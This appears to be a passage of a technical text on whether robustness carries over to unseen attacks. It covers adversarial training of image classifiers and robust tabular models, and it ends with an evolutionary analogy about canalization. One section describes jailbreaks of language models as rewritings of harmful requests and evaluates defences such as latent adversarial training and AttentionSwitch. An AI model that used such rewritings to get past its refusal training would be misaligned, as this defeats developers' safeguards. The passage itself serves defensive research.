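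### Random noise and other corruptions

Adversarial training has a clearer benefit against random noise. In a linear classifier, the distance from a picture to the decision boundary determines how well the classifier withstands both L2 attacks on that picture and Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the boundary is an L2 distance of 0.1 away, the noise pushes the picture across the boundary 16 percent of the time. If training moves the boundary to a distance of 0.2, this happens 2 percent of the time. Experiments by Ford and colleagues, which Taori and colleagues cite, support a link between robustness to attacks and robustness to Gaussian noise in real networks.

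The benefit doesn't extend to corruptions as a whole. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-C, a test set with many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. Accuracy on it was a roughly constant share of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, with or without adversarial training. On average, then, adversarial training neither increased nor reduced robustness to these corruptions. This fits the explanation about backgrounds, since noise and blur affect the object and its surroundings equally.

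Training on corruptions also carries over unevenly. In Taori and colleagues' study, several models had high effective robustness to corruptions. Robustness to blur or brightness changes was among the better predictors of robustness on newly collected photographs, yet models trained on blurred or brightened pictures gained little on those photographs. Training with both AugMix and DeepAugment, another method of altering training pictures, did carry over to paintings and sculptures, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

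### More data and pretraining

Larger and more varied training sets were the only intervention in Taori and colleagues' study that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were uneven. Training on an additional 300 million images reduced one network's loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. On ImageNet-R, models with extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points.

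The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Adding new kinds of pictures may matter more than adding pictures of the same kind, as with the 60 typed digits.

For tables, pretraining has not solved the problem of rare groups, but it has made DRO more effective. TabPFN-3 is a model pretrained on artificial tables. It takes a new table as context and predicts the missing labels. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested it on five datasets and report these averages, in percent:

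| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| TabPFN-3 with ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| TabPFN-3 with Group DRO | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Pretraining alone added about two points for the worst group, and Group DRO then added almost 25. The method found the groups by clustering the pretrained model's internal representations of the training examples, so no one had to name the groups. It changed only 0.016 percent of the model's parameters.

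A simulation with two common and two rare groups shows how such a small change can have a large effect. TabPFN-3 predicts a label by giving weight to similar examples in the table. The pretrained model could already distinguish the groups, but for a typical member of a rare group, it gave only 23 percent of that weight to examples from the same group. After training with Group DRO, it gave them 56 percent.

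The gains were much smaller when the people in the data came from somewhere new. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict income in one US state and tested them in another, for three pairs of states. Group DRO raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.2 to 68.3 percent, but lowered it from 71.9 to 66.4 percent for models trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan. Another version of the method, whose uncertainty set also lets the inputs move a short Wasserstein distance, averaged 71.9 percent over the three pairs. It scored 70.5 percent on the Massachusetts-Michigan pair, still slightly worse than the unmodified model.

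## Can broader training make robustness carry over?

Broader training can extend protection, but mostly to attacks that resemble those in training. Training image classifiers on ordinary pixel noise barely protects them against warping, but two other methods do protect them. Protection may carry over more easily in language models, because attacks that look very different often contain the same harmful request.

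Training may already have allowed some or all of the changes a held-out attack can make. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attacker foreseen if training allowed every change the attacker can make, and unforeseen if the attacker can make all the changes allowed in training and others too. After training on L-infinity noise of size 8, noise of size 4 is foreseen and noise of size 16 is unforeseen. Many tests fall between these cases because the held-out attack only partly overlaps with the training attacks.

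### Training on several types of noise

The obvious way to prepare for several attacks is to train on all of them. Earlier joint training searched for a harmful change of each type separately, then used either the worst one or all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the searches. At each step, their program tries one small change of each type and keeps the most harmful result:

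$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\underset{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}{\arg\max}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big).$$

Here $\delta^{(t)}$ is the change to the picture after $t$ steps, and $p$ stands for L-infinity, L2 or L1. The vector $v_p$ is the type-$p$ step that should raise the loss fastest, and $P_p$ pulls the result back within that type's limit. The search can start by changing a few pixels a lot and then switch to changing many pixels a little. But the final change always satisfies the limit for one of the types, so this training doesn't cover attackers who combine types to exceed every limit.

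On CIFAR-10, with attack sizes of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the results in percent correct were:

| Trained on | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three, worst case for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| All three, most harmful version | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, every version | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
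| All three, combined search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The combined search also helps to separate real conflicts between attacks from failures of training. In tests on MNIST like Tramèr and Boneh's, a model trained with it withstood all three attacks on 65.2 percent of pictures. Their joint training reached 52.4 percent, and 71.8 percent would have been possible if the attacks did not conflict. The combined search closed about two thirds of this gap, so that part of the apparent conflict was a failure of training.

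All of this protection is against attacks used in training. To test whether it carries over to unseen attacks, Maini and colleagues left L2 noise out of the combined search on MNIST. Accuracy against a gradient-based L2 attack fell by only 2 percentage points.

However, L2 noise is a close relative of the other two types. In a linear model with weights $w$, the worst L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks lower the score by $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$, $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$ and $\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2$. Because $\|w\|_2^2$ is never larger than $\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, the L2 attack can't do more harm than the worse of the other two as long as

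$$\varepsilon_2\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

The MNIST sizes were 10 for L1 and 0.3 for L-infinity, so the L2 limit is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The L2 attack in the test had size 2. On its own, the L1 limit would guarantee protection only against L2 changes of up to 0.36, and the L-infinity limit only up to 0.3. Real networks aren't linear, but the calculation suggests that training on both L1 and L-infinity noise covers much of what an L2 attacker can do.

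Blur, compression and other common corruptions resemble the training attacks less. The network from the combined search classified 74.2 percent of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 66.0 percent for an ordinary network and 82.7 percent for the network trained only on L2 noise. On corrupted pictures, the two adversarially trained networks kept 91 and 92 percent of their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adding L1 and L-infinity noise to the training therefore gave no extra protection against corruptions. Maini and colleagues write that there is no principled reason to expect protection beyond the attacks used in training.

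Robustness may carry over a little further when networks are trained to have certificates, or proofs of robustness, against several types of noise. Jiang and colleagues trained networks for certificates against both L2 and L-infinity noise. They then tested certificates against changes left out of training, including rotation, scaling and brightness changes, as well as attacks on a small patch of the picture. On CIFAR-10, they report improvements of up to 6.8 percent for geometric and brightness changes and 16 percent for patch attacks, but on MNIST the figures were only 0.6 and 8.5 percent.

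### Merging specialists

Another approach is to train specialists separately and combine their weights. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two or three copies of the same network. One may learn from unaltered pictures, another from L-infinity noise and a third from L2 noise. A further network, the global learner, holds a running average of their weights. After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, the method starts resetting the copies to the global learner's weights every five passes, which keeps them from drifting too far apart.

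These are results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent correct:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Merged: unaltered and L-infinity | 89.1 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 77.7 |
| Merged: L-infinity and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| Merged: all three | 88.0 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 77.8 |

Merging clearly helps against the attacks used in training. Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score of 55.7 percent for the network merged from L-infinity and L2 specialists, but this is the average of its scores against the two attacks. A score based on the worst case for each picture, like Maini and colleagues', couldn't exceed 46.2 percent. For the combined search, which Wang and colleagues retrained for comparison, the corresponding limit is 46.1 percent.

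Only the last column tests transfer, and it covers corruptions instead of new attacks. The gain from 75.2 to 77.8 percent seems to come from better overall accuracy. On corrupted pictures, the standard network kept 89 percent of the accuracy it had on unaltered ones, and the network merged from all three specialists kept 88 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger number of specialists, but adding the L2 specialist to the other two raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by only 0.1 points.

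Their comparison with rival methods on corruptions is also doubtful. They report 45.8 percent for the combined search, while Maini and colleagues found 74.2 percent. Both papers report about 75 percent for L-infinity training, so different test pictures are unlikely to explain the gap.

### Measuring changes as people see them

The methods so far add more types of noise or combine them better. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, changed the way to measure a perturbation. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, uses a learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS. It puts two pictures through an image classifier and compares the activations, the numbers that the classifier's layers compute on the way to an answer. After rescaling, the activations for picture $x$ form a long list $\phi(x)$, and the distance between two pictures is

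$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Two pictures are close if they produce similar activations in a neural network, even if many of their pixels differ. The network can be the classifier being trained or a separate one, such as AlexNet, an older image classifier. An attacking program searches within a chosen distance of the original for the picture that most misleads the classifier, and the classifier then trains on that picture.

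To check the measure, the researchers showed people an original picture and an attacked one for a second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack. The average AlexNet distance for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94).

They then tested classifiers of 100 ImageNet categories against five attacks. The version that used its own activations withstood all five on 32.5 percent of pictures, compared with 12.3 percent after L2 training and 0.5 percent after L-infinity training. Their results also allow a calculation of the transfer fraction for each attack:

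| Attack | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (trained) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| L2 | 0.09 | (trained) | 0.92 |
| JPEG | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Warping (StAdv) | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Recolouring | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Perceptual training protected better than L2 training against warping and recolouring, which pixel distances measure badly, but it was no better against JPEG and L-infinity attacks.

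Perceptual training is closer to preparing for foreseen attacks than the phrase "unseen attacks" suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues describe noise and warping attacks as lying almost entirely within the set of changes that people can't see, which their method tries to approximate. Dai and colleagues likewise point out that the perceptual attack includes a large part of the others. Perceptual training is still useful because the designer doesn't have to list the attacks in advance.

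Results at two training attack sizes support this reading. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training at size 1 gave 64.5 percent accuracy against StAdv, higher than the 53.9 percent from training on StAdv itself. At size 0.5, accuracy was only 5.8 percent. Training at the smaller size probably left out most of the warps that StAdv uses.

But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because it guarantees protection only if a network withstands every attack in the perceptual set. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet classifier to 2.4 percent accuracy. Perceptual training made most of the weaker attacks in the set less effective, but it didn't make the network robust to the whole set.

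The CIFAR-10 network trained at size 1 was less accurate than the one given L-infinity training. It got 71.6 percent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 86.8 percent, and 28.7 percent under L-infinity noise, compared with 49.0 percent.

### Penalizing unstable outputs

Dai and colleagues keep an ordinary training attack but add a penalty to the loss. Their method, variation regularization, looks for the two allowed versions of a picture whose outputs differ the most. The training objective for each picture is

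$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2,$$

where $S(x)$ contains the altered versions that the training attack allows, $h$ gives the network's features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so the features are its output scores. The average of the second maximum over the data, without $\lambda$, is called the variation.

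The argument for this penalty has two steps. First, when a stronger attack $T$ replaces the training attack $S$, the loss grows by at most a constant times the variation over $T$. A designer can't measure this variation without knowing $T$, so the second step assumes that it can't exceed some increasing function of the variation over $S$. If so, reducing the variation over $S$ in training also lowers the bound for the unknown attack.

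The three-pixel cat classifier shows when this works. Its weights are (2, −1, 1), so L-infinity noise of size 0.1 can move the score by up to 0.4 in either direction, a variation of 0.8. Noise of size 0.2 gives a variation of 1.6. The second variation is twice the first whatever the weights are, so reducing one reduces the other. But suppose the training attack could change only the first pixel. A model could then ignore that pixel and have no variation in training, while an attacker could still change its answer by changing the other two.

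Dai and colleagues prove that the link exists for linear features and noise limits such as L1 and L2, provided the features respond at least somewhat to changes in every direction. In 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks, they also found that the upper limit on variation under one type or size of noise rose roughly linearly with variation under another. They caution that the bound on the loss can be very loose and that the link may not exist for neural networks in general.

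In their experiments, each held-out test includes the training attack, so a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands both. These are results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent correct:

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | L-infinity 12/255 | L2 size 1 | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
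| L-infinity 8/255 with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| L2 size 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 size 0.5 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

The final column also includes a recolouring attack, but it hardly tests the method, because in the L-infinity-trained networks it caused no mistakes that the training noise hadn't already caused.

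The penalty helped most against StAdv, the most distant of the attacks. In the L2-trained network, it raised accuracy against StAdv by almost 34 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 3. This is the strongest evidence here of protection against a different type of attack, because few noticeable warps fall within a small L2 limit. The L-infinity-trained network gained less and lost 10 points on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised that network's accuracy against all the attacks only from 2.4 to 3.5 percent.

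The penalty also works with perceptual training. Adding it to training at size 0.5 raised worst-case accuracy over L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks from 2.1 to 24.9 percent, close to the 27.8 percent from perceptual training at size 1. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 85.1 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for training at size 1. Training on a larger set of perturbations and reducing variation within a smaller set may give similar protection.

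### Can designers predict protection against unseen attacks?

A designer can measure robustness to the training attack but not to attacks nobody has thought of. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to unseen ones, using 706 adversarially trained classifiers. The six held-out attacks were larger noise of the training type, a different type of noise, StAdv, recolouring and two perceptual attacks.

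Average accuracy against the held-out attacks was 18 points lower than against the training attack for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, 42 points lower for L2-trained ones, and 22 points lower for ImageNet networks. A few of the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models illustrate the differences, in percent correct:

| Model | Training attack | Average over six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BDM, the larger version | 70.7 | 35.8 |
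| AS | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| HE | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 26.5 |
| FBF | 43.3 | 24.8 |

BDM's accuracy is 27 points higher than FBF's against the training attack, but only 11 points higher against the held-out attacks. HE ranks 70th against the training attack but does almost as well as the best model against the held-out ones. Its protection may be real, though gradient masking can also produce a score like this.

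Li and colleagues found that a model's robustness to the attack it was trained on is a good predictor of its robustness under many shifts, including changes in the pictures themselves. But robustness to noise correlated poorly with robustness to attacks that aren't defined by a limit on pixel changes, such as warping and recolouring. So a model's score under noise is a reasonable guide to its score under slightly different noise, but a poor guide to its score under most other attacks.

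They also looked for techniques that give more protection than this trend predicts. Extra data, altered training images, newer network designs, larger models and unsupervised pretraining gave little or no protection beyond the trend. This is consistent with the gains against L1 and L2 attacks from very large L-infinity-trained networks, because those networks also became more robust to the training attack. Four training methods showed potential to exceed the trend's predictions, including variation regularization and the methods behind AS and HE.

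### Language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, write it as

$$P_{\mathrm{j}}=\mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}}),$$

where $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is a request that the model would normally refuse and $\mathcal{T}$ is a way of rewriting it. An attack succeeds if the model's response fulfils the original request. Different families of attack use very different rewritings, but $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$ can stay the same.

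A chatbot can fulfil a disguised request only if it works out, at least partly, what the request is. A defence that responds to the request itself might therefore work against disguises that weren't in its training. Attacks on image classifiers may have less in common, since changing a picture's pixels and warping it may exploit different weaknesses.

Adversarial training on prompts pairs harmful requests and jailbreaks with refusals. The training data also need harmless requests with useful answers, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's internal activations. If $h_\theta$ is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest, the aim for a harmful request $x$ with desired refusal $y$ is

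$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The program searches for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a refusal least likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. A real attacker can't edit the activations of a model behind a chat window. But this training could still help if many differently worded jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model, because one set of internal changes would then cover them all. As with perceptual training, this depends on how large the changes are allowed to be and how their size is measured. A jailbreak may move the activations further than $\varepsilon$, and some of the training may be wasted on internal states that no prompt can produce.

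*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides a direct test of training on one family at a time. The defence selects a small number of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and learns how strongly to scale them. The researchers trained it on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks written by people, on jailbreaks that a program had optimized, or on all three. Here are the results, in percent:

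| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected, average | Harmless requests let through | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| Optimized jailbreaks only | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| All three | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

Over-refusal (refusing requests that the model should answer) varied little, so the single-family versions did not reach their scores by refusing much more often.

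The version in the first row was trained on harmful requests without any jailbreaks, yet it rejected almost as many attacks on average as the version trained on all three families. One would expect this if the defence learned to recognize the requests rather than particular jailbreaks.

An average can hide a low score in one family, though. If the 96.4 percent average covered three families equally, the defence would have rejected at least 89 percent of the attacks in each. With ten families, it could have rejected as few as 64 percent in one of them. Working out how much of the protection came from training would also require comparing these scores with those of the undefended model.

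The choice of test attacks matters too. Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks into seven types, and 23 of them belong to three: attacks guided by a model's internal scores, attacks written by another language model, and attacks based on human persuasion strategies. A defence tested on an attack it wasn't trained on may therefore still face a similar one. A broad test should include other types too, such as attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and attacks that exploit weaknesses in particular languages. Xu and colleagues also warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one won't necessarily stop the other.

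By contrast, the rerankers discussed earlier gained no protection against inserted sentences from training on edits. Those attacks are all meant to change a score, but they don't have to share a message that a defence could recognize.

### Variety, shared causes and similarity measures

Training on a variety of attacks helps, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks on L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks together, then tested them against an unseen perceptual attack. Accuracy was 10.6 percent after training on the average loss over the four attacks, compared with 6.3 percent after L2 training alone and 26.6 percent after perceptual training. The transfer fraction rose from 0.24 with L2 training to 0.40 with the average loss. But choosing one of the four attacks at random for each training step gave only 1.8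 percent accuracy, so how the attacks were combined mattered at least as much as how many there were. For *AttentionSwitch*, training on three families of harmful examples was no better than training on one.

A shared cause seems to matter more than the number of attacks used in training. Training on L1 and L-infinity noise together protected against L2 noise because all three attacks exploit related properties of the weights, at least in a linear model. In the language-model experiment, the shared cause is probably the harmful request. Without such a connection, there is little reason to expect protection to transfer when a designer adds more attacks, which may be why broader noise training helped so little with corrupted pictures.

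A better similarity measure can help even when the attacks' pixel changes look unrelated. Laidlaw and colleagues found that noise, warping and recolouring attacks that people notice about equally often have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L-infinity distances. L2 training would need such a large limit to cover them all that the classifier would perform poorly, while perceptual training can cover them with a moderate limit.

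None of these explanations fully accounts for variation regularization, which uses a single attack and an ordinary pixel limit. It relies on the assumption that if outputs are stable under small noise, they will also be more stable under other changes. This worked surprisingly well against StAdv, although the proof covers only linear features and types of noise, not warping.

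## Why would natural selection buffer organisms only against conditions they have met?

A gene variant that keeps a fish's form constant in salty water doesn't affect survival or reproduction in a lake that never turns salty, so natural selection can't make it more common there. Biologists therefore expect populations to evolve buffering against conditions they have met, much as adversarial training protects best against the attacks used in training. This argument assumes that separate mechanisms buffer against separate conditions. Hidden genetic differences that appear in unusual conditions aren't enough evidence for it, because they can accumulate without any buffering.

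### Waddington and Schmalhausen

Members of a wild species tend to look alike even though their genes and surroundings differ. The Soviet zoologist Ivan Schmalhausen, in *Factors of Evolution* (1949), and the British biologist Conrad Waddington, in *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), attributed this constancy to stabilizing selection. Hermisson and Wagner explain in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness* that both men saw canalization, the buffering that keeps forms constant, as a property that evolves for its own sake. If the average form is the best one, every departure from it lowers fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring. Selection should therefore favour any mechanism that makes departures smaller.

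In Waddington's 1957 model, a factor such as temperature varies between places or over time and changes a trait, but the best value of the trait stays the same. A genotype that produces the best value at every temperature has an advantage over one whose trait changes with temperature, but only if the temperature varies.

### A simplified model of selection on sensitivity

Suppose that several environmental factors affect one trait, each with its own sensitivity:

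$$z=\theta+\sum_i b_i e_i,\qquad w=1-k(z-\theta)^2.$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $\theta$ is its best value, and $e_i$ is how far factor $i$ is from its usual level. The sensitivity $b_i$ is the change in the trait per unit of that factor. Fitness $w$ falls with the squared distance between $z$ and $\theta$, and $k$ sets how quickly.

To find the average loss of fitness, square the sum. The average of $e_i^2$ is the variance $V_i$ of the factor, and if the factors vary independently, the products of different factors average zero. This leaves

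$$\text{expected loss}=k\sum_i b_i^2V_i .$$

Each factor adds $kb_i^2V_i$ to the loss, where $b_i$ is the sensitivity to that factor and $V_i$ is the factor's variance. Lowering $b_i$ reduces the loss at a rate of $2kb_iV_i$, which is the strength of selection on that sensitivity. If the factor has never varied, $V_i$ is zero, so there is no selection on $b_i$, however large it is.

An imaginary lake fish has an adult length that changes by 0.5 mm per °C and by 0.5 mm per gram of salt per litre. Being 1 mm from the best length reduces fitness by 1 percent, so $k$ is 0.01. The lake's temperature has a variance of 4, so it typically differs from its average by about 2°C. Its salinity is constant, so the variance is 0.

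Temperature then costs the fish 0.01 × 0.5² × 4, or 1 percent of fitness. A gene variant that halves the sensitivity to temperature reduces this loss to 0.25 percent, an advantage of 0.75 percent. A variant that halves the sensitivity to salt has no advantage. If the salinity later rises by 6 grams per litre, the fish will be 3 mm from their best length and lose 9 percent of their fitness. The salt variant would have cut this loss to 2.25 percent, but selection did not favour it under the lake's past conditions.

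The model implies only that selection on sensitivity to an unfamiliar factor has not lowered that sensitivity. The sensitivity may still be low for other reasons, such as the physics of growth.

If the best length shifts by $a$ mm per degree, the loss from temperature becomes $k(b-a)^2V$, and selection moves the sensitivity $b$ towards $a$ instead of zero. Waddington's model is the case where $a$ is zero. Whatever the value of $a$, selection still can't adjust the response to a factor that never varies.

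### A condition met once in 1,000 generations

Now suppose that the lake does turn salty, by 6 grams per litre, but only in one generation out of 1,000. The average squared deviation in salinity is 36/1,000, or 0.036. These are the effects of each condition on the imaginary fish:

| Condition | Average squared deviation | Average loss of fitness | Gain from halving the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
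| Varying temperature | 4 | 1% | 0.75% |
| Constant salinity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salty water once in 1,000 generations | 0.036 | 0.009% | 0.007% |

Selection now acts on sensitivity to salt, but genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, can outweigh it. Drift is stronger in small populations. As a rule of thumb, it outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the effective number of breeding individuals. With 1,000 breeding fish, this threshold is 0.05 percent. The advantage of buffering against temperature is 15 times that, while the advantage of buffering against salt is about a seventh of it. Selection for the salt buffer would outweigh drift only with more than about 7,400 breeding fish.

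Even this comparison overstates the salt buffer's chances, because it averages the advantage over time. The variant gains nearly 7 percent in the salty generation and nothing in the other 999. A new variant starts as a single copy, and if it has no effect on fitness, it has only about a 1 in 500 chance of surviving for 1,000 generations. Most such variants would disappear before the lake turned salty. If the buffer also used enough energy to lower fitness by just 0.01 percent in every generation, it would lose more than it gained, even in an enormous population.

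Severe conditions can be an exception. The loss grows with the square of the deviation, so a rise of 12 grams per litre causes four times the loss of a rise of 6. If some fish already carried the buffer and the salt killed almost every fish without it, a single salty generation could make the buffer common. Hermisson and Wagner accept that disasters may spread robustness further when robust populations or species survive and others die out. But they argue that robustness must first evolve through selection among individuals under more usual conditions.

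Drift also limits buffering against familiar conditions. As selection lowers the fish's sensitivity to temperature, the benefit of lowering it further shrinks. At 0.11 mm per degree, temperature lowers fitness by only 0.05 percent, which is the drift threshold for 1,000 fish. From there, even a variant that removed all the remaining sensitivity would have too small an advantage to spread reliably.

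### Separate or shared mechanisms

The conclusion that buffering stops at familiar conditions holds only if separate mechanisms control the fish's sensitivities to heat and salt. If a single mechanism controls both, a gene variant that halves both sensitivities would spread because of its 0.75 percent advantage under varying temperature. The fish would then become less sensitive to salt, although their ancestors never encountered it.

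A side effect can also do harm. A variant that halves the sensitivity to temperature but doubles the sensitivity to salt has the same 0.75 percent advantage as long as the salinity stays constant. After it spreads, a rise in salinity of 6 grams per litre moves the fish 6 mm from their best length instead of 3 mm, and they lose 36 percent of their fitness instead of 9 percent.

A standard result from quantitative genetics covers all these cases. When only temperature varies, the average sensitivity to salt changes in each generation by approximately

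$$\Delta \bar b_{\text{salt}}=-2k\,b_{\text{temp}}V_{\text{temp}}\times \mathrm{Cov}(b_{\text{temp}},b_{\text{salt}}),$$

where the covariance measures whether the gene variants that raise one sensitivity also tend to raise the other. A covariance of zero gives no transfer. If it is positive, buffering against heat also brings some buffering against salt. If it is negative, the fish become more vulnerable to salt. The model alone can't determine which case is most common in nature.

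Fraser and Schadt (2010), in *The Quantitative Genetics of Phenotypic Robustness*, searched the mouse genome for regions that affect how much a gene's activity varies, and found suggestive evidence of such regions for hundreds of genes. The variants that buffered against genetic differences were distinct from those that buffered against environmental ones. Most of the environmental buffers worked differently in males and females and acted on genes elsewhere in the genome, whereas the genetic buffers worked the same way in both sexes and often lay close to the gene they affected. This supports the assumption that separate mechanisms buffer against genetic and environmental differences, but two environmental stresses, such as heat and salt, might still share a mechanism.

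Robustness can also arise without any selection for buffering, which Hermisson and Wagner call intrinsic robustness. One possible example is a chain of chemical reactions in a cell, whose output levels off as an enzyme's activity increases. Suppose the output is $x/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the enzyme's activity. If $x$ is 1, halving it lowers the output by a third. If $x$ is 9, halving it lowers the output by only 9 percent. Selection for higher output would therefore make the cell less sensitive to anything that impairs the enzyme, including a toxin its ancestors never met.

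### The 1997 model

Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, worked out when stabilizing selection makes a trait less variable. They let genotypes differ in their environmental variance, the spread among individuals that their genes don't explain. Hermisson and Wagner summarize the basic relationship as

$$\bar m=m_{\max}-k(V_G+V_E),$$

where $\bar m$ is the population's average fitness and $m_{\max}$ is the fitness of an individual with the best trait value. $V_G$ is the variance due to genetic differences, and $V_E$ is the variance due to small, uncontrolled differences in surroundings and development. Any gene that lowers $V_E$ raises average fitness, so selection favours it. Organisms meet this kind of disturbance in every generation, so rarity isn't an obstacle.

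The evolution of insecticide resistance in wild Australian blowflies fits the model. The mutation that first made the flies resistant also disturbed their development and made their left and right sides less alike. In later generations, selection favoured other genes that reduced this side effect. Hermisson and Wagner regard the case as clear evidence that environmental robustness evolves in nature, although selection may have favoured those genes for another benefit.

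If selection always favours a lower $V_E$, one might expect it to fall to zero, but nobody has ever observed a trait without environmental variance. Wagner and colleagues examined two possible reasons. One is that a mutation that makes a trait less variable may also shift its average. If the average starts at the best value, a mutation that lowers the variance by $v$ and shifts the average by $s$ changes fitness by roughly

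$$k(v-s^2).$$

The mutation has an advantage only if $v$ is larger than $s^2$. As the variance shrinks, there is less left to remove, and eventually the shift lowers fitness more than the buffering raises it. Stronger stabilizing selection doesn't help, because $k$ multiplies both effects equally. Wagner and colleagues likewise found a limit that doesn't depend on the strength of selection. They note that this conflicts with experiments by Stearns and colleagues, who found less variability in fruit-fly traits that matter more for fitness.

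The other possible reason is that buffering genes do harm elsewhere in the body. In the fish example, better buffering that halved the environmental variance due to temperature would raise fitness by 0.5 percent. A variant that did this but lowered fertility by 1 percent would not spread unless stabilizing selection were more than twice as strong. Wagner and colleagues found that if buffering genes are as harmful as typical mutations that affect fitness, environmental canalization can evolve only under very strong stabilizing selection.

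Genetic canalization is harder to explain, although organisms have always had mutations. The advantage of a gene variant that dampens the effects of other genes is

$$s_c=kCV_G,$$

where $C$ is the strength of the dampening. Stabilizing selection removes the very genetic variation that would make the dampening useful. Suppose that $k$ is 0.01, $V_G$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.1, for an advantage of 0.1 percent. If selection becomes twice as strong and halves the genetic variation, the advantage is still 0.1 percent. Wagner and colleagues found that very strong selection can even prevent genetic canalization, by leaving too little variation to dampen. The traits that matter most for survival are therefore not necessarily the best buffered against mutation.

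The mutation rate also limits how strongly selection can favor a gene that dampens the effects of mutations. In a population where new mutations balance those that selection removes, mutations reduce average fitness by about twice the rate at which they arise for the trait. If that rate is 0.001, a dampening gene can have a fitness advantage of at most 0.2 percent, and most would have much less. Wagner and colleagues concluded that for traits with typical amounts of mutation, genetic canalization evolves too slowly to matter for evolution within a species. It is more likely to evolve in large populations, at high mutation rates, and for traits that depend on many genes.

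Mixing between populations adapted to different places could also help by maintaining more genetic variation. Another possibility is that robustness to mutation evolves as a by-product of robustness to the environment, an idea called the congruence hypothesis.

### How rarity shelters genetic differences

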